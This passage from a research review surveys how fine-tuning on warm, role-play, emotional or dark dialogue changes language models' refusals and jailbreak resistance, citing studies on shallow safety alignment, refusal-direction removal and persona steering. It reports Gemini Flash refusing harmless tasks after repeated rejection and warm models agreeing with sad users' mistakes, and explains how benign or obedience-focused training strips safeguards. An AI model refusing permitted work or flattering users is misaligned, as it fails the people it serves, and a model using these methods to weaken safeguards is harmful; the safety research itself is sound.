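The warm and original models refused AdvBench's harmful requests at similar rates. Along with Wu and colleagues' experiment, this is good evidence that training can change a model's manner without affecting how often it refuses direct harmful requests. It is weak evidence about jailbreaks, because AdvBench's requests are direct.

The choice of training data may have preserved the models' refusals. Ibrahim and colleagues sampled equally from six types of conversation, including refusals, to avoid teaching the models to comply with harmful requests. They identified refusals by phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "Unfortunately", so some of these replies were probably ordinary apologies. A hobbyist's collection of tender conversations would normally contain far fewer refusals, so a model trained on it might not keep refusing harmful requests as reliably.

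Warmth training also changed how often models declined harmless questions. The 2025 version of the paper counts replies containing phrases such as "I cannot" or "as an AI" among 14,000 answers to medical questions from each model. The original Llama 70B gave 633 such replies, the cold version 710 and the warm version 50. In Llama 8B, the number fell from 708 to 56 after warmth training. Because the cold version's count didn't fall, warmth rather than fine-tuning in general seems to have made Llama 70B more likely to answer. However, the phrase search may have missed some of the warm models' refusals, and Mistral Small declined more often on all four tests after warmth training.

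These counts affect the error rates slightly. Ibrahim and colleagues excluded refusals from the accuracy figures, except on the conspiracy questions, so the warm Llama models were scored on hundreds of medical questions that the original models had refused to answer. A model's refusal rate on AdvBench can stay stable even when how often it attempts a diagnosis changes a lot.

The training conversations were ordinary ones about code, creative writing and personal advice. Ibrahim and colleagues think the intimate dialogue used for real companion apps could have stronger effects, but they didn't train on any.

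### Health-tuned models in emergencies

Some developers train on conversations with people in distress. *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025), for example, describes using SFT on healthcare dialogue to make LLaMA3 better at understanding and soothing emotions. It's natural to expect such models to also be better at noticing when someone is in danger.

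An early test gave little support to this. In *Risks from Language Models for Automated Mental Healthcare* (Grabb, Lamparth and Vasan, 2024), clinicians wrote 16 sets of messages from imagined users with symptoms such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The researchers collected unsafe replies that Llama 2 70B Chat had given to some of the psychotic and manic users. They showed these conversations to several models and asked whether the user was in a mental health emergency and whether the reply was safe. MentaLLaMA and PMC-LLaMA are released models fine-tuned for mental health or other health applications.

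| Model | Recognised the emergency | Recognised the reply as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 100% | 10% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 96% | 45% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 65% | 18% |
| MentaLLaMA 7B | 57% | 57% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 51% | 12% |

The health-tuned models recognised fewer emergencies than any of the ordinary Llama 2 models. But every conversation in this part of the test was an emergency, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Llama 2 7B Chat may have done something similar, since it recognised every emergency but called 90% of the unsafe replies safe. MentaLLaMA was best at spotting unsafe replies.

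PMC-LLaMA's score partly reflects trouble following instructions. The model gave no usable answer to the emergency question 17% of the time, and 61% of the answers it did give were correct.

In direct conversations, both health-tuned models sometimes gave users in crisis potentially harmful information, including instructions for self-harm. The researchers dropped two other medical models from the comparison because all their replies were unsafe or failed to address the user. Most of the ordinary models also failed some of these tests.

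These results don't show what health training did to the models, because the comparison has no matched control. Grabb and colleagues used models that different groups had already trained, and those models differ in data and training methods as well as subject matter. All of them are also obsolete, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

### Refusals that offer support

*PsychoSafe* aims to change how a model refuses. Its examples cover suicide and self-harm, sexual crimes, substance use, weapons and violence. Each reply declines the request supportively, offers a brief calming or self-help step, points the user to outside help and ends with brief encouragement. Such a reply could be much more useful than a bare refusal to someone asking about ways to hurt themselves.

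The researchers tried both a system prompt and fine-tuning on Qwen3.5 27B. A judge model scored 500 replies on whether they refused, used a psychological strategy, referred the user to outside help and addressed what the user had written. The original model averaged 71.85 out of 100 with a minimal system prompt and 92.03 with a long prompt that set out the whole approach. Referrals improved the most, followed by the use of psychological strategies, so the higher score doesn't mainly reflect more frequent refusals.

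Fine-tuning produced near-perfect rates of refusal and referral but made the replies less relevant to the user's message. The training data probably explain this. The researchers wrote only 14 replies by hand and matched them to thousands of prompts, so each reply appears an average of about 500 times in the training set. Another model wrote the reasoning that precedes each reply, but the replies themselves couldn't address the specifics of a user's message. The prompted model, by contrast, had instructions to mention the user's situation and vary its wording.

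The new style worked well on the kinds of request in the training data but generalized poorly to others. *PsychoSafe* recommends more varied training data so that models learn when a supportive intervention is appropriate. The current examples pair unsafe prompts with refusals, so a model trained only on them has no examples of sensitive but harmless questions that deserve a normal answer. It might give a crisis line to a nurse who asks about safe doses. Warmth training carries the opposite risk because its replies reassure the user even when there is something to object to.

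### Distress in the model's own replies

Soligo and colleagues studied models that express distress themselves. Their judge, Claude Sonnet 4, picked out the most negative passage in a reply and scored it from 0 (no negative emotion) to 10 (extreme distress). A mild "I am confused" would score 1 or 2, and "I am going insane" 5 or 6. Repeated attempts didn't count unless the model used openly emotional language. The scale therefore measures what a model writes, and the researchers don't claim it measures feelings.

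The tests collected 4,000 replies from each of nine models. The prompts included unsolvable puzzles, easy factual questions and messages from real users. Some of the rejections were insulting or sarcastic. In the longest puzzle conversations, more than 70% of Gemma 3 27B's runs scored 5 or more, compared with less than 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies contained harsh self-criticism in complete sentences, while Gemma's sometimes deteriorated into capital letters, crying faces and broken grammar.

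The pattern may not be limited to Google's models. In an earlier, less formal test, Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal behaved similarly, averaging 3.61 by the fifth turn, compared with Gemma's 4.13. Individual scores can be misleading, though. One OLMo reply received a 5, apparently because the word "unbearable" appeared out of place in a passage on letter spacing.

Two variations on the test show that both the user's rejections and Gemma's own earlier replies drove its distress. When the user said "Continue" or "Okay" instead of rejecting the answer, Gemma's frustration didn't rise. When the user rejected the answers but the researchers hid Gemma's earlier replies from it, only about 14% of its replies to the puzzles scored 5 or more by the fifth turn, compared with roughly 80% in the normal version. A model fine-tuned on despairing dialogue might grow more distressed in the same way, because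 each gloomy reply would become part of the context for the next. Emotional chats can also move a model away from its default persona, which a later section covers.

The distress came largely from post-training. Soligo and colleagues compared the base (pre-trained only) and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo by having each continue the opening of a reply. They took the openings from Gemma's distressed replies but had Claude paraphrase them so that the style wouldn't favour Gemma. When the opening was a neutral start to a puzzle reply, 6% of the instruction-tuned Gemma's continuations expressed strong frustration, compared with 2% of its base version's and none of the instruction-tuned Qwen's or OLMo's.

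The base models were much more alike. When given an opening to a text question that already included its first emotional words, base OLMo continued with strong frustration 14% of the time, compared with 8% for base Gemma and 5% for base Qwen. Post-training then reduced this tendency in OLMo and increased it in Gemma. This fits the view that a pre-trained model can write in many voices and that later training affects which ones it uses. Google hasn't released the details of Gemma's post-training, so the researchers couldn't determine which part caused the increase.

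### Calming Gemma

To produce calm examples, Soligo and colleagues added reassuring messages to the puzzles, such as a reminder that proving a puzzle impossible also counted as success. This lowered Gemma's average frustration in three-turn conversations from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of the replies still scored 5 or more. The researchers kept only conversations in which every reply scored 0 or 1, then removed the reassurance so that Gemma would learn to stay calm without it.

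The DPO training data paired 280 of these calm replies with frustrated ones to the same puzzles. One pass through the pairs cut the share of replies scoring 5 or more from 35% to 0.3%, averaged across the tests. The improvement extended to factual questions and everyday prompts that the training hadn't covered, and Gemma's scores on mathematics, reasoning and emotional understanding didn't fall. In Petri's open-ended interviews, Gemma's expressions of negative emotion dropped to about the level of Llama 70B and Qwen 32B.

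Supervised fine-tuning on 650 calm replies, mixed with 500 ordinary examples, did not reduce frustration even on the puzzles. A second version used replies from Gemma in the role of a teacher who enjoys explaining why a puzzle can't be solved. This version made the distress slightly worse.

Soligo and colleagues suspect that the length of the replies was partly responsible. When the user rejected answers in an insulting or disappointed tone, Gemma's replies averaged 447 words before training, 836 after the first kind of SFT and 1,074 after the teacher version. After DPO, they averaged 433. The longer SFT replies also contained a higher proportion of words to numbers and symbols, which left more room for emotional language.

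The "calm" examples may also have been less calm than their scores suggest. One example that the judge scored 0 includes the line "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase." SFT would have taught Gemma to write such lines, whereas under DPO an apology that appears in both replies of a pair should have less influence on the model.

The experiment doesn't prove that DPO is better than SFT in general, because the two training runs also differed in the amount of data, learning rate and number of passes. SFT on other examples can reduce frustration, as it did in Jhaveri and colleagues' experiment with mathematics solutions.

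The DPO model was better at avoiding a spiral than at getting out of one. When the researchers gave it most of a very distressed reply and let it finish, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or more. That share was lower than the original Gemma's but similar to the base model's.

Two experiments suggest that the training changed Gemma internally and didn't just teach it to hide its distress. Training adapters in only the last 20 layers, which are closest to the output, wasn't enough to reduce the distress, while adapters in a few central layers worked almost as well as adapters throughout the network. The researchers also measured how strongly the internal states of the original Gemma and the DPO model favoured about 1,200 emotion words while each processed the same frustrated conversations. Negative emotions peaked at about 1.5 standard deviations above normal in the original and 0.5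 in the DPO model. However, this method could miss a state that the model doesn't associate with emotion words.

Soligo and colleagues didn't test refusals of harmful requests or resistance to jailbreaks, so their results concern persona alone. But distress sometimes led models to refuse harmless tasks. After repeated rejections, Gemini Flash said it would stop attempting the prompt the user wanted and wouldn't answer messages saying "Wrong". Refusal tests with long, discouraging conversations could detect this kind of over-refusal, which single questions would miss.

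### Training a model to express distress

Comforting data teach a model to answer with care when a user writes that nothing matters any more, but despairing data would teach it to write such messages itself. As a side effect, a model trained on comforting data may agree with a sad user's mistakes, as the warm models did, while one trained on despairing data may give up on tasks it could do, as Wu and colleagues' models did after learning to treat themselves as incapable.

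A brief literature search in October 2026 found no study that used SFT to make a chat assistant express distress as itself, though one may exist. Wu and colleagues came closest, but their models spoke as an ordinary person, not as an AI. Ishikawa and colleagues trained models that spoke as themselves, but used reinforcement learning instead of SFT and rewarded human-like feeling in general rather than distress specifically.

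Soligo and colleagues' pairs would be a good starting point for such a study. Each pair contains a calm and a frustrated reply to the same puzzle, so researchers could train one copy of a model on the frustrated replies and another on the calm ones. The two training sets would match in topic and number of examples, and all the replies would come from Gemma. Testing both copies on harmful requests and jailbreaks would show whether learning to express frustration affects safety. The study would not cover despair about death or the model's own existence, which may have different effects from frustration over arithmetic.

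Researchers have also made models express distress without any training. *The Pain Axis* (2026) reports that when a direction associated with pain was strengthened in models' internal states, they called themselves failures, worthless and empty, but hardly ever mentioned a body. Some of the larger instruction-tuned models also wrote reassuring lines such as "your feelings are valid", mixing distress with comfort. A model fine-tuned to express despair might do the same, since most chat models have already learned to console people.

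## Tests of refusals and jailbreak resistance after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on ordinary questions and answers can weaken a model's refusals, sometimes severely. Weaker refusals after training on dark dialogue are therefore evidence that the dark content is responsible only if the decline is larger than the one ordinary fine-tuning causes.

### The 2023 experiments

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained the chat models GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat on three kinds of data. The harmful data paired harmful requests with harmful answers. The identity-changing data gave the model a new name and a completely obedient character. The benign data came from public collections of everyday instructions, including Alpaca and Dolly.

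They then sent each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, without any jailbreak, and had GPT-4 score the replies from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of replies that received a 5, the most harmful score. The starting rates vary because each dataset came with its own system prompt.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | After | Llama 2 7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8 | 88.8 | 0.3 | 50.0 |
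| 100 harmful examples | 1.8 | 91.8 | 0.3 | 80.0 |
| 10 identity-changing examples | 0 | 87.3 | 0 | 68.2 |
| Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 | 0.6 | 12.1 |

The run on ten harmful examples updated Llama's weights only five times. Benign data weakened refusals much less, but after training on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful kind of answer to almost a third of the requests. After every benign run, the models complied more readily with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other kinds, so a test made up mostly of violent requests could miss much of the weakening.

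The identity-changing data look the most relevant to self-referential dialogue, because the model learns to state who it is. None of the ten examples contained toxic language, and no moderation tool that Qi and colleagues tried flagged them. But the examples also trained the model to obey and to open its answers with a fixed phrase of agreement, and the test prompts copied the wording of the training prompts. The original models refused under the same system prompt, so the prompt alone doesn't explain the result, but the new identity, the training to obey, the fixed opening or the copied wording might.

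Training a model to call itself a lonely lighthouse keeper does not teach it to obey people. To test whether a new identity alone weakens refusals, Qi and colleagues would have needed a matched control with an equally strange identity that was disobedient or neutral. The model that Chua and colleagues trained to say it was running on a toaster would have served well. Without such a control, Qi and colleagues' result is best read as a warning about training for obedience.

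### How much ordinary data costs

Later work has confirmed that benign data can weaken refusals, but how much depends heavily on how the model is trained. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two newer models on randomly chosen Alpaca examples, with two seeds per setting. They tested the models on the same 330 requests as Qi and colleagues, now known as HEx-PHI. They call the result an attack success rate, but the requests contain no jailbreak, so the test measures plain refusals. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies.

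| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.3 |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4 | 63.6 |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2 | 57.9 |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8 | 9.1 |

Fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples removed most of Llama's refusals when training could change every weight. With LoRA, which most hobbyists use, the same hundred examples did not weaken its refusals. Five thousand examples weakened refusals a lot in Llama and very little in Qwen.

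When all weights were trained, Llama's score on the academic exam MMLU fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Guo and colleagues used a high learning rate and small batches, both of which Qi and colleagues had found to worsen the loss of safety. General damage to the model doesn't fully explain that loss, though, because Qwen lost fewer than 5 points on MMLU after 100 examples while its harmful replies rose by 56 points.

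Extra safety training before fine-tuning gave little protection. Guo and colleagues taught one copy of Llama to refuse with 256 further examples and another with about 10,000, until neither gave a harmful reply to any test request. Fine-tuning all the weights on 100 Alpaca examples then raised the rate of harmful replies to 85.7% for the first copy and 59.6% for the second. A perfect refusal score before fine-tuning is a poor predictor of how well the refusals will survive it.

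LoRA isn't always safe either. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B after LoRA training on school mathematics problems, though harmful data caused a larger one. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) describes the same problem in models that take spoken input.

These results set a high baseline for judging the effects of dark dialogue. Suppose a developer trains Llama 3.1 8B by LoRA on 5,000 bleak conversations and finds that it now complies with 40% of harmful requests. Training on Alpaca led to slightly more compliance than that, so the bleak content may not be the cause. If the developer had used LoRA with only 100 conversations, a rise to 40% would be well beyond anything Guo and colleagues saw from ordinary data, and the content would be a more plausible cause.

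### The first words of a reply

One explanation for why harmless examples affect refusals is that safety training changes little more than how a reply begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) calls this shallow safety alignment. A safety-trained model differs from its pre-trained version mainly in the probabilities it assigns to the first few tokens of a reply, where it has learned to put a refusal.

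One can measure this by comparing the two models' predictions at each position $t$ of a reply:

$$D_t=\sum_v p_{\text{safe}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log\frac{p_{\text{safe}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{p_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where the sum runs over every possible next token $v$. The value, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the models agree completely. If safety training reached the whole reply, $D_t$ would stay high throughout. *ShallowDefend* (2026) restates the finding that in current models the difference lies almost entirely in the first few tokens.

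A hypothetical example shows why this makes refusals fragile. Suppose a model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 97% of the time. When it opens any other way, it complies 90% of the time, much as the pre-trained model would. It then complies with 0.03 × 0.9, or 2.7%, of harmful requests. If fine-tuning lowers the share of refusing openings to 50% and changes nothing else, compliance rises to 45%. SFT on helpful answers could easily cause such a drop, because every example trains the model to open with something other than a refusal.

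The 2024 paper supports this account with an experiment in the other direction. A model with no safety training became about as safe as a safety-trained one when it was made more likely to open its replies with a refusal. Guo and colleagues found something similar in their damaged models. When they made each reply begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", harmful replies fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the copy with 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the copy with 10,000. Because the judge graded harm rather than the presence of an apology, the models must usually have continued with something harmless. They had kept most of their ability to refuse but lost the habit of starting with a refusal.

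The account also links plain refusals to jailbreak resistance, since some jailbreaks work by getting the model to begin its reply agreeably. Training that makes the model less likely to begin with a refusal might therefore weaken both. Vennemeyer and colleagues' data are suited to checking this, because they measured harmful compliance with and without jailbreaks as training went on.

Fine-tuning on dark monologues might be especially damaging to a shallow safeguard, which depends on the first few words of a reply, or it might have little effect. A model that learns to begin every reply with a sigh and a remark about the dark will also begin its replies to harmful requests that way. But this opening can lead into a refusal as naturally as into compliance, and no published experiment has compared the two.

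### Harmless examples that resemble harmful ones

Another explanation is that some benign training examples resemble harmful ones. In 2024, He, Xia and Henderson searched for the benign examples most similar to harmful ones, comparing either the model's internal states or the weight changes each example would cause. Fine-tuning on those examples weakened safety. Lists, bullet points and mathematics were common among the damaging examples. Harmful answers are often step-by-step instructions, so training on steps for repotting a fern may push the weights in a similar direction to training on steps for something dangerous.

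Guo and colleagues' results limit this explanation. They used He and colleagues' method to pick the 100 Alpaca examples that least resembled harmful data, and trained the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B on them. Harmful replies still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% after training on 100 random examples. The two sets were well matched in size and source, so the comparison suggests that resemblance worsens the loss but isn't necessary for it. A second selection method gave less consistent results. For the copy with 10,000 safety examples, the supposedly safer selection led to more harmful replies than the random one (70.6% against 63.4%).

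Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, argue that what an example looks like matters less than what behaviour it changes. Training a cautious model to answer harmless requests it would otherwise refuse teaches it to replace refusals with answers, and under some conditions it then answers harmful requests too. In three models, this kind of data weakened refusals much more than clean, ordinary benign data did, although all the training answers were harmless. The study tested direct requests, not jailbreaks.

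This could matter a great deal for dark dialogue. A cautious chat model may decline to speak as a murderer, describe its own death or discuss despair without reciting a helpline number. A dataset that trains it to do these things contains many examples of answering where it would have refused, while a dataset of ordinary cooking questions contains almost none. If Wang and colleagues are right, this difference alone could make dark dialogue weaken refusals more than cooking questions do. The effect would then be smaller in a model that was already willing to write such dialogue, and the dark tone would not be its cause.

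*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists further causes that researchers have proposed, including that safety depends on a small number of weights, that models revert towards their pre-trained behaviour, and that the similarity between the new data and the safety-training data matters. These explanations are compatible with each other and with both of those above.

### Role-play training, character by character

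*Beware of Your Po!* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed safety tests of character training. The researchers trained 95 versions of Llama 3 8B, one for each English-speaking character in RoleBench. The average refusal rate on AdvBench's direct requests fell from 98.5% to 74.8%.

Further tests on ten characters included two more models. Four of the characters were broadly good, four were broadly bad, and two were hard to classify. Among the trained models, the refusal rate for harmful requests was 94.0% for Queen Catherine, 88.9% for Stephen Hawking, 44.7% for Gaston (the vain hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*) and 23.5% for Freddy Krueger (the murderer from *A Nightmare on Elm Street*).

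Zhao and colleagues had no control trained on neutral data, so the average fall could partly reflect fine-tuning in general. The differences between characters are more informative. The models trained to play Queen Catherine and Freddy Krueger had the same kind of training, and the 70-point gap between them is too large to blame on fine-tuning alone. The gap is consistent with Tang and colleagues' finding that more villains in the training data meant lower scores on a safety quiz. However, besides villainy, the two characters' lines also differ in vocabulary, formality and how they treat the person they're talking to.

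The grading probably exaggerates the gap, because GPT-4o judged only whether a reply explicitly rejected the question. In one published example, a user asks what would happen if he gave his mother bleach to drink, and the Gaston model laughs and replies that no one drinks like Gaston. The reply is callous and omits an urgent warning, but it doesn't help anyone commit a crime. Under this grading, a villain who mocks the user, boasts or changes the subject scores worse than a queen who politely declines, even if neither gives harmful help. Some of the 70 points must therefore come from a change in persona, but measuring how many would require a second judge that graded harmfulness.

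The drop in refusals also varied between models. Training all weights lowered the average refusal rate across the ten characters and three sets of direct requests from 95.1% to 73.0% in Llama 3 8B, from 94.3% to 81.3% in Qwen2.5 7B, and from 98.1% to 91.4% in Gemma 2 9B. LoRA lowered the rate less in Llama (to 83.3%) but more in Gemma (to 85.7%), so the pattern Guo and colleagues found with Alpaca doesn't always hold.

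### Jailbreak tests of the role-play models

Unlike most work on benign fine-tuning, this study measured jailbreak resistance as well as plain refusals. Zhao and colleagues recorded how often each model still refused under five published attacks. When all weights were fine-tuned, Llama's average refusal rate fell from 78.8% to 46.1%, while Qwen's and Gemma's rose slightly. On these averages, role-play training appears to make some models harder to jailbreak.

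The individual results suggest otherwise, because the rise comes from two attacks that hide the request in a code or cipher. Zhao and colleagues think these attacks failed because the role-play models had become worse at decoding such text. They didn't test this, but it is consistent with the short, chatty training data. The table compares these two attacks with the others, using averages calculated from the published results. Higher percentages mean more refusals.

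| Model | Request left readable, before | After | Request encoded, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 96.7 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.7 | 69.9 | 0.5 | 13.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.3 | 30.5 | 12.5 | 39.1 |

When the request stayed readable, resistance fell in all three models. With LoRA, it fell in Llama and Gemma but rose by about 2 points in Qwen.

A fall in jailbreak resistance can reflect a fall in plain refusals, since a model that already answers a direct request doesn't need to be tricked. The attacks used requests from AdvBench, so their results can be roughly compared with refusals of direct AdvBench requests. The original Llama refused 98.5% of requests when asked directly and 96.7% under the readable attacks, a difference of about 2 points. The role-play versions refused 76.4% and 46.6%, a difference of about 30 points. Role-play training therefore seems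 to have weakened Llama's resistance to jailbreaks beyond its effect on plain refusals. In Qwen the attacks made slightly less difference after training than before, and in Gemma slightly more. These small differences are weak evidence because the attacks used only 50 or 100 of AdvBench's 520 requests.

Su and colleagues' evil models became much less resistant to jailbreaks, which is consistent with the Llama result, but this test also lacked a neutral control. A trained role can also protect against jailbreaks. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model to adopt a safety-minded role for this purpose.

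### Limiting the loss in role-play training

Zhao and colleagues' remedy, SaRFT (safety-aware role-play fine-tuning), identifies the training examples that are riskiest for a given character, and keeps the model close to its original behaviour on those. To find them, it compares how probable the model considers an example reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ under different system prompts. One prompt, $c$, describes the character, and another, $u$, adds instructions to behave unsafely. The scores are

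$$s_{\text{role}}=\log p(y\mid c,x)-\log p(y\mid x),\qquad s_{\text{unsafe}}=\log p(y\mid u,x)-\log p(y\mid x),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the original model gives to the reply, and $p(y\mid x)$ is its value with no system prompt. SaRFT marks an example as risky if $s_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the larger of the two, which means that the unsafe instructions make the reply more likely than the character description alone does.

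Training then minimises

$$L=L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda L_{\text{KL}}.$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual SFT loss on all the examples. $L_{\text{KL}}$ is a KL divergence like the one above, and grows as the model's predictions on the risky examples move away from the original model's. The researchers set the constant $\lambda$, which controls the weight of $L_{\text{KL}}$, separately for each character.

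The method marked about 41% of Gaston's examples and 20% of Hawking's as risky. Gaston's risky lines were more abrasive and exaggerated than his others, while Hawking's sounded less like him. A villain's most characteristic lines may therefore also be the most damaging, while staying in character seems to help when the character is decent.

| Model | Refusals before training | After ordinary role-play training | After SaRFT |
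|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.1% | 73.0% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.3% | 81.3% | 92.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.2% |

With SaRFT, role-play scores stayed about the same as with ordinary training. Resistance to the readable attacks also improved, to 64% in Llama, 76% in Qwen and 36% in Gemma. This recovered much of the loss, though Llama remained well below its starting level.

Careful selection of examples accounts for only part of SaRFT's gain. When Zhao and colleagues applied the same penalty to an equal number of randomly chosen Llama examples, the refusal rate rose 10 points to 82.9%, compared with a 14-point rise for SaRFT. A developer who doesn't want to score every line of a script could get most of the benefit by keeping the model close to its original behaviour on a random share of the data.

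### Emotionally heavy data

*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* is the closest safety test of emotionally heavy dialogue. Its researchers used LoRA to train four models on sets of 1,431 conversations each. EmpatheticDialogues contains conversations about emotional situations, and ESConv contains emotional support conversations. Another set, from PersonaFuse, has blunt and sceptical users. For three of the models, the table gives the percentage of 300 harmful requests they didn't refuse.

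| Training data | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | SmolLM3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 37 |
| EmpatheticDialogues | 75 | 88 | 59 |
| ESConv | 55 | 44 | 41 |
| PersonaFuse, blunt users | 36 | 43 | 34 |

The fourth model, Llama 3.1 8B, already failed to refuse 94% of the requests before fine-tuning, so its refusal rate could hardly fall further. In the other three, two equally large sets of sympathetic conversations had very different effects, so "emotional data" is too broad a category to call safe or unsafe as a whole. Conversations with difficult users did no harm, which is mildly reassuring for anyone fine-tuning on dark dialogue in which only the user is hostile.

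The study calls these figures jailbreak rates, but the requests were direct. Fine-tuning on EmpatheticDialogues also made the three models somewhat worse on a separate set of 265 prompts, 165 of which used attack-style wording. Both tests counted any reply without a refusal phrase as harmful, so sympathetic replies that gave no harmful help could account for part of Qwen's rise from 40% to 75%.

A second experiment used the same source conversations and changed only how GPT-4o rewrote them. When it made the assistant's replies warmer, following Ibrahim and colleagues' method, two of the four models complied with a larger share of direct harmful requests. Ibrahim and colleagues had found no such change, but they used other models and deliberately kept refusals in their training data. When the rewriting also made users blunter and had the assistant calm them down warmly, all four models did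 better on both tests than before training. After correcting for four comparisons, the researchers found that this version clearly did significantly better than warmth alone on direct requests only in Llama.

### Existential and self-referential data

None of these experiments isolates existential or self-referential content. Qi and colleagues combined a new identity with obedience, Zhao and colleagues trained on fictional characters, and the empathetic conversations are about the user's troubles. The closest evidence on refusals without a jailbreak is that Wu and colleagues' models kept refusing after training on dark beliefs about the self. There is no comparable result for jailbreak resistance.

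The explanations above suggest two things to measure before training on such dialogue. If the loss comes from the first words of replies, it should depend on how the example replies begin, so a dataset in which the gloomy character sometimes opens by declining should do less damage than one in which he never does. If the loss comes from replacing refusals with answers, it should depend on how many of the training prompts the original model declines. A developer can measure both in an afternoon, then choose control data that match the dark dialogue on each.

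## What measurements inside the model show

Refusal tests and questionnaires measure only what a model writes. If training on bleak monologues changes a model's tone and makes it refuse less often, these tests can't show whether one internal change caused both effects. Researchers look for a shared cause by measuring the model's internal state while it reads and writes.

### Finding a direction and testing it

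A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model's state for that token is a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B). To find an activation direction, researchers collect these states when a trait is present and when it is absent, average each set, and subtract:

$$d = \bar h_{\text{present}} - \bar h_{\text{absent}}.$$

Averaging cancels most of what varies from reply to reply, such as the subject, and keeps whatever differs consistently between the two sets.

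Suppose a state had only two numbers, averaging (4, 5) in ordinary assistant replies and (1, 1) in role-play. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives a direction $v$ = (0.6, 0.8) of length 1. A state's position along $v$, written $\langle h,v\rangle$, is found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The assistant average has position 6.4 and the role-play average 1.4. A new state of (2, 1) has position 2, so it is closer to the role-play average.

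Measuring a position can only show that it correlates with the trait. Steering adds a multiple of $v$ to the state while the model writes, which tests whether the direction is enough to produce the trait. Replacing $h$ with $h-\langle h,v\rangle v$ removes the direction and tests whether the trait depends on it. In the example, (2, 1) becomes (0.8, −0.6), whose position is 0. Any change to the state might disturb the model, so a good experiment repeats the operation with a random direction.

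The two sets must also differ only in character. A villain's replies differ from an assistant's in vocabulary too, so subtracting one set from the other would mix both differences. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, avoided this by having a model read the same reply twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. The reply's wording was identical, so the difference reflected how the prompt had described the speaker.

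Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction by subtracting a model's average internal state on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. When researchers remove this direction, chat models answer many harmful requests that they would normally refuse.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction in models' internal states that corresponds to the default persona. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from tutor and reviewer to ghost and hive, and answer the same 240 questions in each. This direction is the average state of the default assistant minus the average state in replies where the model fully took on a role.

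Two checks support this interpretation. In all three models, a statistical search for the largest source of variation among the roles found a similar direction, with consultants and reviewers near one end and bards and ghosts near the other. Steering also had the expected effect. When prompted to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally answered "Qwen", but when steered away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

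Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. These models may tend to write this way when something pushes them far from the assistant persona, regardless of what the training text said about consciousness. That could explain some of the transcripts in which a hobbyist's model writes mystically about its own existence.

Steering a model along the axis also affects how well jailbreaks work. Lu and colleagues used 1,100 prompts that told a model to play someone likely to comply with a harmful request. These drew harmful replies 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of request without a jailbreak. Steering towards the assistant end made harmful replies much rarer. Refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models, because the models mostly still answered, but harmlessly. For example, when Llama was told to play an eco-extremist and asked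 how to disrupt polluting businesses, it suggested boycotts instead of sabotage. A test that counted only refusals would have missed most of this improvement.

Much of the axis seems to exist before a model learns to be an assistant. When the researchers steered pre-trained models along it, the models more often described themselves as having helping jobs, such as therapist or consultant, and less often as having a religious purpose. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that trait directions from early in pre-training still steered the finished OLMo 3 7B model. Both results support the view that post-training selects and adjusts a character the model could already write.

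### Drift within a conversation

Lu and colleagues then measured how models moved along the axis during conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations in each of four areas, with another model playing the user. The models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. All three models moved away in this way with each of three simulated users.

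The model was furthest from the assistant end after messages such as demands that it describe its experience, complaints that it was hiding behind its training, requests for a particular literary voice, and painful personal disclosures. Practical questions and requests to edit text kept it near the assistant end.

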